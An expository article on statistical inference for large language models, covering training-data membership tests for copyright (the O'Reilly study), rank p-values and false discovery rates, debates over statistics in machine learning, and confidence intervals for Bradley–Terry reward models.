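# Statistical inference for the alignment and copyright questions of large language models

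## Two questions about language models, and the statistics needed to answer them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models from huge collections of books, web pages and code, then adjust them so that their answers suit users. Each step raises a question. The alignment question is whether the model behaves as people want and as its developer intends. The copyright question is whether the developer used a particular copyrighted text to build it.

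Reading the program does not answer either question. A model consists of billions of unlabeled numbers, and developers seldom publish a list of their training data. Outsiders therefore have to put inputs into the model, record the outputs, and use statistical inference to work out how much of the pattern chance could explain. For the alignment question, developers have to do the same.

OpenAI tested its own GPT-5 models for alignment in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The study used a survey of about 1,000 people from 19 countries, which OpenAI had already used to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, many on contested subjects such as universal basic income. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and rated written criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10.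 The researchers reduced these criteria to about four per request and checked the answers of five GPT-5-family models against them. The answers typically met about two of the four. The researchers gave a 95% confidence interval for each model's score and warned that opt-in participants judging invented requests were a weak basis for claims about people in general.

The copyright case concerns O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books that keeps most of their text behind a paywall. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, asked whether OpenAI had trained on that text without a licence. Tim O'Reilly, the second author, is the publisher's chief executive. They cut 34 books into 13,962 passages of roughly 120 words and tested OpenAI's models with multiple-choice questions, each offering the original passage and three machine-written paraphrases.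 Because models can favour a particular answer position, they asked each question with its options in all 24 possible orders.

A model should find the original text more often for a book it trained on than for one published after its training data ended. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showed that pattern on the paywalled text, with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores above a randomly chosen newer one, so 0.5 means no difference. The comparison used 24 books, only five of them newer, and a sample that small can produce a fairly high AUROC by chance.

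### How a model scores a text, and how developers train it

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers.

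The same probabilities also measure how well the model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. An auditor feeds in the text and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the likelihood of the text. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$,

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25. The likelihood is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.01. A whole chapter has an absurdly small likelihood simply because it is long, so auditors usually average the logarithms instead and convert the result into perplexity:

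$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big\}.$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. The perplexity of the four-token text is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2. The model's average uncertainty at each step was therefore the same as for a choice among just over three equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is relevant to copyright because models tend to predict the text they trained on better than comparable new text (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*). But a low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a text was used in training, because a text such as a standard software licence is easy to predict whether or not one particular copy was in the training data. The auditor therefore needs to know what the text's perplexity would have been if the developer had left it out.

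*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. Meta used 15 trillion tokens to pretrain a fairly small version of Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, many of them from paid labelers.

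The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and people mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. This second model gives each answer a score, the reward, that estimates how much people would like it. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers with a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. The penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and discourages it from repeating a few high-scoring replies.

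Copyright disputes mostly concern pretraining, although fine-tuning data can be protected too. The alignment question is largely about what fine-tuning and RLHF achieved.

### Hypotheses, errors and intervals

A hypothesis test begins with a default claim, the null hypothesis, and measures how unusual the data would be if that claim were true. In Niu and colleagues' test, the null is that a document was not in the training data. This puts the burden of proof on the accuser, since an auditor flags a document only when the evidence against the null is strong. In an alignment study, the null might be that people prefer the answers of two models equally often.

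The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of seeing evidence at least as strong as what was observed. To compute it, Rosenblat and colleagues kept the scores of the 24 books fixed, randomly shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" 5,000 times, and calculated the AUROC each time. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, the real labelling is equivalent to a random shuffle. The AUROC reached the observed value of 0.82 in 1.4% of the shuffles, so p = 0.014.

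To reach a yes-or-no decision, an analyst fixes a cutoff called the significance level, often 0.05, before seeing the data and rejects the null when the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, which here would mean accusing a developer of using a book it never used. A valid test at level 0.05 rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. A useful test also needs power, the probability of rejecting a false null, because a test that never rejects makes no type I errors but detects nothing. Power grows with the strength of the signal and the amount of data.

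To show the size of an effect, which a p-value does not give, researchers report a confidence interval. This is a range computed from the data by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.82, the interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96, or from modest recognition to near-perfect separation. It was computed with the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing one, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the procedure over many uses, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

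The meaning of a bootstrap interval depends on what is resampled. Hitzig and colleagues resampled conversations and kept the ratings fixed, so their intervals reflect how far a model's score might shift with other requests of the same sort. The intervals do not cover the further shift that could come from a different thousand people.

Testing many items at once brings a different kind of error. Imagine a publisher with 1,000 books, of which a developer used 100. The publisher tests every book at level 0.05, and the test has 80% power. On average it flags 80 of the books that the developer used. It also flags 45 of the 900 that the developer did not use, so more than a third of the list is wrong even though every single test kept its promise. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the measure that fits this situation. If $R$ is the number of items on the list and $V$ the number that do not belong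 there, then

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over repetitions and the maximum avoids dividing by zero when the list is empty. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which comes up again with whole collections of documents, chooses the cutoff so as to keep this rate below a target. Since the FDR is an average, a particular list can still turn out worse than the target.

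### A p-value from ranks

No formula describes how the perplexity of an unused book should behave, but an auditor can do without one given enough comparison texts that the developer certainly did not use. Auditors call a text in the training data a member and a text outside it a non-member. They score the target text and the non-members the same way, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of membership, and check where the target ranks among them.

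The argument assumes only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Loosely, they are equally likely to turn up in any order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give two familiar cases: independent draws from one population, and draws without replacement from a finite list, like cards from a shuffled deck. The observations need not be independent. The words inside a book depend heavily on each other, but this doesn't matter because the observations are whole documents.

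Now take $n$ non-members and one target, and suppose the null is true, so that the target is a non-member as well. Suppose also that all $n+1$ scores are exchangeable and, for the moment, that no two are equal. Write the scores down from highest to lowest and ask which of them belongs to the target. Exchangeability makes every position equally likely, so the target comes first with probability $1/(n+1)$, in the top two with probability $2/(n+1)$, and so on. If $k$ comparison scores are at least as high as the target's, the target sits in position $k+1$, and the rank p-value is

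$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}.$$

Under the null, $p$ is at or below $r/(n+1)$ when the target lands in the top $r$ positions, which happens with probability exactly $r/(n+1)$. A true null therefore gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed. A poor score reduces the test's power but does not lead to more false accusations.

If exactly one of 99 non-members scores at least as high as the target, then $k=1$, $n=99$ and $p=(1+1)/(99+1)=0.02$. A book not used in training would rank in the top two of a hundred only 2% of the time. An auditor would reject the null at level 0.05 but not at 0.01.

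With 99 comparison texts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, because the numerator is always at least one. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking argument to detect machine-written text. It derives the general requirement on the number of comparison documents, which is at least 999 for a test at level 0.001. It also counts every tied comparison score in the numerator, which can only raise the p-value, so the guarantee still holds. If all the scores are equal, $p=1$.

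The "+1" counts the target itself among the texts being ranked. Without it, the p-value in the worked example would be 1/99, about half the correct value, and a target that beat all 99 comparison texts would get a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises software that omits the "+1" when using random shuffles and shows that the omission often raises the type I error rate. The difference is negligible with 5,000 shuffles, as in the O'Reilly study, but would matter with only a few dozen comparison books.

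The inference therefore depends on exchangeability, which is hard to arrange, as the O'Reilly case shows. The suspect books are older than the comparison books, so a difference in scores could come from changes in subject or style. Rosenblat and colleagues respond that each quiz question compares a passage with paraphrases of itself, and that splitting the books at made-up earlier dates separated them less well than splitting them at the real cutoff. These checks are sensible, but they don't replace random assignment.

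The comparison group was also flawed, because two of the five "unseen" books had been partly available before the cutoff. Their publisher releases draft chapters early. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the mistake weakened the evidence of training. Dropping one of the two books raised GPT-4o's AUROC over all passages from 0.79 to 0.86. In another study, a similar mistake could as easily exaggerate the evidence.

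Niu and colleagues bound the effect of such departures. Suppose the real distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event. The chance that an unused document gets a p-value of 0.02 or less can then rise from 0.02 to at most $0.02+\delta$. An auditor cannot tell from the ranks how large $\delta$ is, and has to argue that it is small from how the comparison texts were obtained.

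### How people misread p-values

A p-value of 0.02 means that if the developer had left the book out, a score at least this extreme would occur 2% of the time. This is different from the probability that the developer left the book out, which also depends on what share of books the developer used. In the example of the 1,000 books, the developer had not used 36% of the flagged titles. If the developer had used only 10 of the books, the same test at the same level would flag about 8 of them and about 50 others, so roughly 86% of the flagged titles would be books the developer had not used.

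The mistake is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every group, from students to professional statisticians. One of those studies asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives it a probability, and 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both parts correctly.

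A small p-value also doesn't show that the null hypothesis is the assumption at fault. Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation depends on all the assumptions together, including that nobody ran several analyses and reported the most striking. A small value means that the data fit this full set of assumptions badly. The faulty assumption could be that the books weren't used, or that old and new books are comparable.

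Conversely, a large p-value does not show that a model wasn't trained on the books. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff as GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.56 on the paywalled text (p = 0.36). OpenAI may still have included the books in its training data. A small model may retain less of what it trained on, which would leave the quiz with little power. The confidence interval also runs from 0.28 to 0.83, so the data are compatible both with no recognition and with recognition as strong as the 0.82 that raised suspicion about GPT-4o.

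## The statisticians' case that language models need statistical inference

Companies have built language models with little use of tests and intervals like those in the O'Reilly and GPT-5 studies. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025, revised January 2026) that the field needs more of them.

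Su considers a language model a statistical model because it learns from data and generates text at random. Su also assumes that language models will remain black boxes, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. From these premises, Su concludes that inference from inputs and outputs is often the most practical way to study language models, and perhaps the only way for some problems.

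### Prediction and inference

Language models are statistical in a broad sense, since training one to predict the next token amounts to fitting a curve to an enormous data set. Su cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who credits the progress of AI to computation and data and writes that statistics came to dominate the field. Because Sutton's "statistics" includes, as Su acknowledges, neural networks and every other algorithm that learns to predict, its dominance is not a reason to use p-values.

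Su's claim concerns a narrower kind of statistics, which he defines by drawing on the statisticians Leo Breiman and Bradley Efron. In 2001, Breiman divided the field into two cultures. In one, statisticians treat the process behind the data as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. In the other, which Breiman called data modeling, they write down a model with meaningful parameters and estimate them. Efron calls this second kind of work "estimation and attribution".

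Suppose a company records which of two chatbot answers people choose. A predictive algorithm predicts the next choice, and the company keeps it if its predictions are accurate. An inferential analysis might estimate how much being longer raises an answer's chance of being chosen, with a confidence interval around the estimate. The two approaches are often combined. For example, a reward model is a predictive neural network, but it is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians introduced in 1952.

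### The first premise: data and randomness

Su sees two differences between language models and earlier predictive algorithms such as image classifiers. Language models convert almost any text, including code and mathematics, into numbers, so their abilities depend heavily on the data their developers chose. They also draw each token at random, whereas a classifier typically gives one fixed label.

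Statisticians can exploit this randomness without understanding the network that produces the probabilities. One of Su's examples is speculative sampling, a way to make a large model write faster. A small, quick model proposes several tokens in a row, and the large model checks them, which takes less work than generating them. Let $Q(x)$ be the small model's probability for a token $x$ and $P(x)$ the large model's. The software accepts the proposed token with probability

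$$\min\left\{1,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right\}.$$

At the first rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max\{0,P(x)-Q(x)\}$ and starts again from there.

In a case with only two possible tokens, the large model might give them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model 0.5 each. Half the time the small model proposes the first token, and the software always accepts it. The other half it proposes the second, which the software accepts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second token therefore appears 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the time. In the remaining 0.2 of cases the software rejects the second token and substitutes the first, which brings the first token's share to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The output therefore has exactly the large model's distribution.

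This is probability theory rather than inference in the narrow sense, because the software has both distributions and there is nothing to estimate or test. Watermark tests are a better example for Su, because an investigator must decide from a finished text whether it contains a hidden random signal.

The O'Reilly and GPT-5 studies would need statistical inference even if the models were completely deterministic. A developer can remove most of the randomness in a model's output by always taking the most probable token, but GPT-4o's confidence interval would still have been wide because the researchers were generalizing from a small sample of books.

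Xihong Lin, a statistician at Harvard, raised a more basic difficulty at a town hall during the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference of statisticians. Lin asked whether anyone really wants to make inferences about a model's trillions of parameters, most of which have no clear meaning. If not, Lin asked, what is the population when the training data come from countless sources across the internet? *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains the full record of the town hall.

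In the copyright question, the unknown to be inferred is fairly clearly a yes-or-no fact about a document. In alignment, it might be the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and then somebody has to decide which people and which requests count.

### The second premise: a lasting black box

Su gives two reasons to expect that language models will stay opaque. First, the largest have close to a trillion parameters or more. Second, no single design is correct. Most leading models use the Transformer architecture, but quite different architectures also work well, as do several optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters during training. Developers choose among them largely by trial and error. Su therefore doubts that anyone will derive a model's behavior from a few laws, as physicists can for simpler systems. He compares the study of language models to biology, where researchers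 test hypotheses about organisms whose mechanisms they only partly understand.

The argument from scale is the better of the two. Many designs of engine work as well, and engineers understand them.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a network produce a given behavior. Su thinks their results are too local, and take too many resources to produce, to explain a whole model. He also expects understanding to keep lagging because developers keep replacing the models. That forecast extrapolates from the years since 2012, when deep neural networks took off, and could be wrong. Even if understanding caught up, alignment researchers would still have to check that an explanation found on some inputs holds on others, and to ask people what they want. Outsiders investigating copyright would gain little as long as companies keep the parameters of their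 best models private.

Even if nobody can derive a language model's behavior, statistics may not be able to describe it either. Su cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simple rule predicts what they will do. But a small statistical model is also a simple rule, and it could fail for the same reason. Rank p-values avoid this problem because they require only exchangeable scores, not a description of the system. A method that does describe the system must be shown to work on new cases.

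Scaling laws have done this well enough for developers to plan with them. Su quotes this version:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for any model, because natural text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from training runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, quadrupling the number of parameters would halve the second term and leave the others unchanged. Developers can use the fitted formula to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, without knowing what happens inside the network. The fit is less informative about a model trained in a new way.

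Because model designs keep changing, Su doesn't expect a single statistical theory of language models. He predicts a "mosaic" of methods for particular problems and outlines twelve areas, including human feedback, watermarking, hallucination and the choice of training data. The O'Reilly and GPT-5 studies are consistent with this prediction. Both used the bootstrap, but no common theory links a quiz about books to ratings of chatbot answers.

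### Problems that secrecy creates

Language models are opaque partly because they are proprietary, not only because they are complex. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman welcomed Su's paper but noted that some of the problems it describes arise for this reason. For example, developers want to stop competitors from using a large model's answers to train a cheaper one. Statisticians could help make those answers less useful for training, though Hullman would much prefer to work on something else. Su's paper also gives the example of tests that detect when a company has changed the model behind its service without telling customers.

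The copyright question requires statistical inference largely because the training data is undisclosed. If OpenAI published a complete list of the books it trained on, O'Reilly could look up its titles without a statistical test. Disclosure would help much less with alignment, because researchers would still have to find out what people want and how the model behaves on requests nobody has tried yet.

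### Progress without inference

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, disputes that the field needs more classical statistics. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) mocks the checklist that authors must attach to papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In 2021 the checklist had one line about error bars. By 2024 NeurIPS asked authors to explain what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them and what assumptions they made, but still did not require them to release their code. Recht sees no evidence that the rules improve the papers, and says the big advances of the past 15 years came from people trying what felt right.

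In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) adds that classical inference, by which he means significance tests, error bars and similar claims about unseen data, has given machine learning bad advice. Two examples give this some support. At the town hall, Lin recalled thinking that ChatGPT had so many parameters that it must be overfitting, or fitting its training data so closely that it would fail on new text. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* gives the other example. Statisticians told researchers to lock their test data away, practitioners did the opposite, and the benchmarks in some sense still worked.

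Recht's history is about invention, where a bad idea wastes some computing time and rivals can run the code to see whether it works. But if someone wrongly accuses a company of using a book, or wrongly declares a model safe, the mistake may come to light only after it has done harm. Recht himself understands why regulators require statistical tests before they approve a drug.

He also argues that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. The O'Reilly study supports this, since its confidence interval does not account for the age difference between the two groups of books.

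Recht would replace the statistical rules with a strong norm of open code, data and models. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), by the statistician David Donoho, likewise credits recent AI progress to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Such openness would settle many copyright questions better than any test, but a company facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to refuse. Open competition also lets errors through. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues including Donoho, warns that conferences have accepted misleading, flawed and perhaps fraudulent studies.

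Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, objects to the word "need" in Su's title. Language models already exist and do useful work, so in his view new statistical ideas may be important to them but can't be necessary. He also rejects the claim that statistics predicted their failure, since statisticians have studied models with very many parameters for decades. Su answered in the comments that, for some uses, a model is valid only if people can trust it, and that deterministic checks can't establish trust in a system with random output. This claim is narrower than the paper's title and easier to defend. Engineers can build a chatbot without inference, but to estimate how often it will fail on new requests, they have to generalize from a sample.

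### How the profession has responded

Statisticians have taken up the subject quickly, and a small group has done much of the organizing. Su and Linjun Zhang, a statistician at Rutgers University, worked with researchers from Meta on the overview by Ji and colleagues. The overview covers statistics for language models and the use of language models to collect, clean and analyze data. Zhang organized a session on both topics at JSM in 2025. That December the journal *Stat* published a special issue, *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics* (Stats & Data Science Views, 2025), guest edited by Su, Zhang and David Banks of Duke University.

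JSM 2025 also offered a one-day course, *Large Language Models for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (JSM, 2025), for people with no knowledge of language models. The 2026 program included Su's paper and a session on discussion papers from *The American Statistician*. The description of another session, *Statistical Frontiers in Large Language Models* (JSM, 2026), called the statistical foundations of these models "underexplored".

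In 2025, two leading journals, the *Annals of Statistics* and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B*, each published a paper by Su and four co-authors on detecting watermarks. In a talk at Penn State, *How Statistics Can Advance Large Language Models*, Su described deriving the best detection rules for a watermark from OpenAI.

Zhang recommends this division of labor in a November 2025 essay for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *IMS Bulletin*. Zhang's three "axioms" are that industry has made most of the recent breakthroughs, that statisticians are better than many pure mathematicians at modeling messy real-world data, and that their advantage over computer scientists is in measuring uncertainty and evaluating results. From these, Zhang concludes that statisticians should audit and calibrate language models, treat problems such as the misuse of copyrighted data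 as hypothesis tests, and design benchmarks as carefully as clinical trials.

The axioms describe what statisticians are good at, but they don't show that others can't do the work. Zhang counts scaling laws among industry's breakthroughs, so one of the most successful statistical models of these black boxes came from outside the profession. Su warns that if statisticians wait, computer scientists may solve the problems on their own, perhaps less rigorously, and that better methods that arrive later may not replace the early ones.

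Some of the harshest criticism at the 2024 town hall came from Eric Xing, a computer scientist on the panel. He told statisticians to stop fixating on terms such as "uncertainty quantification" and build things that work. If he pours a glass of water safely 100 times, he asked, isn't that enough evidence? Donoho called practically every point Xing made "solid gold".

A test of 100 clean pours is probably enough for pouring water. But someone who spills 3% of the time would still pass that test about once in 20 attempts, and a chatbot that fails on 3% of a million daily requests fails 30,000 times a day. Xing did leave room for theory that explains something consequential, such as uncertainty in a particular language model. Bhramar Mukherjee, a biostatistician at Yale, asked colleagues to accept that they are unlikely to build better language models themselves, and to collaborate rather than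 merely criticize.

Xiao-Li Meng, another statistician, has a similar worry. In *If Statistics Must Die … Let It Go Out with All Its Styles* (2025), he expects the discipline to last as long as humanity but is less sure about the profession, which he thinks issues too many warnings and offers too few usable alternatives. He still defends caution when someone is accused of wrongdoing. His example is a study of suspicious winning streaks in online chess, which concluded that an unexpected streak alone is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of cheating. Meng considers such care essential to prevent misinterpretation in legal settings, though he acknowledges that some readers may find the conclusion anticlimactic.

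## Estimating human preferences, with confidence intervals

Reward models suit classical inference because developers already fit most of them with a textbook statistical model. But they often leave out the uncertainty. If a reward model scores one answer 0.49 and another 0.47, software that uses the scores picks the first, even if the gap is much smaller than the error in estimating it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

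The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability with this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model back past Bradley and Terry to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for tournaments in 1929 and called the scores "playing strengths".

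Rearranging the formula shows that the score difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that people prefer A divided by the probability that they prefer B. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A. The estimated difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.204. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.005 to 0.805, which corresponds to between 50.1% and 69.1% of people preferring A. This interval only just excludes zero, and it relies on a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation gives p = 0.057 for the null hypothesis that people have no preference, so a vote of 60 to 40 is borderline evidence of a preference.

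The votes determine only the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 100.405 and 100, and more votes would not distinguish between them. Statisticians say that only reward differences are identifiable.

### Reward learning as logistic regression

A developer can't poll 100 people about every pair of answers a chatbot might write. A reward model instead describes each answer by a list of features and learns how much weight each feature deserves. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the features of answer $a$ to prompt $s$, which usually come from the inner layers of a language model. In a linear reward model, the score is $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights $\theta$. The log-odds that people prefer $a_1$ to $a_0$ are then

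$$\theta^\top\big[\phi(s,a_1)-\phi(s,a_0)\big].$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose the only features are length, with a weight of −0.5 per 100 words, and the number of cited sources, with a weight of 0.8 per source. An answer with 200 more words and two more sources than its rival has an advantage of −1.0 + 1.6 = 0.6, so about 65% of people should prefer it.

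Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the difference between the rewards of two responses to it, so a score of 2 for a recipe and 1 for an essay doesn't show that the recipe is the better response to its prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, recommend interpreting only the comparisons and rankings a reward model produces, or fixing the level of its scores by convention.

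The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. For example, it rules out cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when the model is wrong, fitting it finds the version closest to the real choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions. A confidence interval around that fit describes the best approximation and could miss the real probabilities however much data the developer collects.

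### Annotators who differ in reliability

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting treats every annotator alike. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let annotators differ in what they call rationality. An annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age and education, prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-c_\gamma(x)\,[r_\theta(s,a_1)-r_\theta(s,a_0)]\}}.$$

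Here $c_\gamma(x)$ is the annotator's rationality. If the true rewards differ by 1, someone with rationality 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, someone with rationality 0 picks it 50% of the time, and someone with rationality −1 picks it 27% of the time. The rationality function is also linear, $c_\gamma(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x)$, with known features $\psi_0$ and $\psi$. Without the first term, which has no adjustable weight, doubling everyone's rationality and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so no data could distinguish the two cases.

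The natural estimates of $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are the values that make the observed votes most likely. With either one fixed, finding the other is a convex problem. But because the model multiplies rationality by reward, the joint problem is non-convex, and an algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum. Liu, Lu and Sun use alternating gradient descent, in which each round improves $\theta$ slightly while holding $\gamma$ fixed, then improves $\gamma$ using the new $\theta$.

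They prove that, from a good enough start, the squared error after $T$ rounds with $n$ comparisons is at most

$$\rho^{T}b^{2}+\frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-1/n$. The first part comes from stopping early. It shrinks by a constant factor $\rho<1$ each round, starting from an initial error of size $b$. The second part comes from having limited data and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, with $C$ a constant.

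With enough rounds and data, the estimates also become asymptotically normal, meaning that their errors follow a bell curve ever more closely. This gives a 95% interval for a reward:

$$r_{\hat\theta}(s,a)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top \hat S\,\phi(s,a)}{n}}.$$

The matrix $\hat S$ describes how precisely the votes determine the weights when the annotators' rationality must also be estimated. The intervals are therefore wider than they would be if rationality were known.

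In simulations with three reward weights and two rationality weights, the 95% intervals for the weights performed as intended. Over 2,000 trials, they covered the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, while their average length fell from 2.55 to 1.26. The 95% intervals for rewards covered the true values only about 92% of the time at all four points tested with 400 comparisons, but coverage was back to 95% with 600.

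### Real annotators and the independence assumption

Liu, Lu and Sun then used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. They converted the ratings into 42,306 pairs and trained on 80% of them. The features were the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022.

Estimated rationality was 0.252 higher for people aged 45 to 54 than for the baseline group, with a 95% interval from 0.247 to 0.257. It was 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English speakers scored 0.009 higher, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014. The researchers call these differences statistically significant.

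The intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because the theory assumes independent comparisons. Each person supplied about 28 pairs on average, and a person's age is the same in all of them, so the evidence about age comes from 1,500 people, not 42,306 independent pairs. A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\kappa$, where $m$ is the number of observations per person and $\kappa$ is their correlation. With 28 pairs and a correlation of 0.1, the intervals would be 1.9 times as wide, and the one for fluent English would include zero. The pairs are also dependent because they share ratings. Someone who gives four answers different ratings supplies six pairs, which are always consistent with one another. A bootstrap that resamples people rather than pairs would deal with both problems.

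The size of the model is also a concern, because the theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow. The PRISM analysis had about 16 training comparisons per weight, while the simulations had at least 40. Logistic regression with many features for its sample size tends to exaggerate effects and understate uncertainty, so the simulations don't establish that the PRISM intervals are reliable.

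The intervals also assume the features are fixed. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, developers usually retrain the whole network when building a reward model, and the intervals leave out the uncertainty this adds. If the true reward is not linear in OPT-1.3B's features, the intervals again describe only an approximation.

Analysts cannot check on real data whether the algorithm started close enough to the true values. The simulations drew starting values between −1 and 1, and their true values all lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Analysts can at least run the algorithm from many starting points and see whether the results agree.

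### Testing whether two answers have equal reward

The null hypothesis is that two answers to the same prompt have equal reward. Liu, Lu and Sun compute a confidence interval for the difference in reward and judge one answer better only if the interval excludes zero. They compared two chatbots, Zephyr-7B-beta and Dolly-v2-7B, on 805 prompts, using one answer from each chatbot per prompt.

For a request to review a science fiction film, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference, −1.138 to 1.183, included zero, so the result was a tie. For a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, Zephyr's reward was 1.445 and Dolly's was −0.101. The interval for the difference, 0.384 to 2.708, was entirely above zero, so Zephyr won. Zephyr gave the recipe for a Bloody Maria, which contains tequila instead of vodka, while Dolly's answer drifted into an unrelated message about a custom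 order. The test established only that the reward model scores Zephyr's answer higher, which does not make the answer correct.

With ties counted as half a win, Zephyr won 50.373% of all prompts, or only six more wins than losses. The researchers offered the comparison as a demonstration, not as a judgment of which model is better.

Their interval also contains a mistake. They add the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that answers from different chatbots are independent. But the error in each reward comes from the same estimated weights, so the errors are correlated. The correct variance is

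$$\frac{[\phi(s,a_0)-\phi(s,a_1)]^\top \hat S\,[\phi(s,a_0)-\phi(s,a_1)]}{n}.$$

If two answers had identical features, their estimated rewards would be equal with no uncertainty, yet the published formula would still give a wide interval. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar features, so the mistake probably turned some wins and losses into ties.

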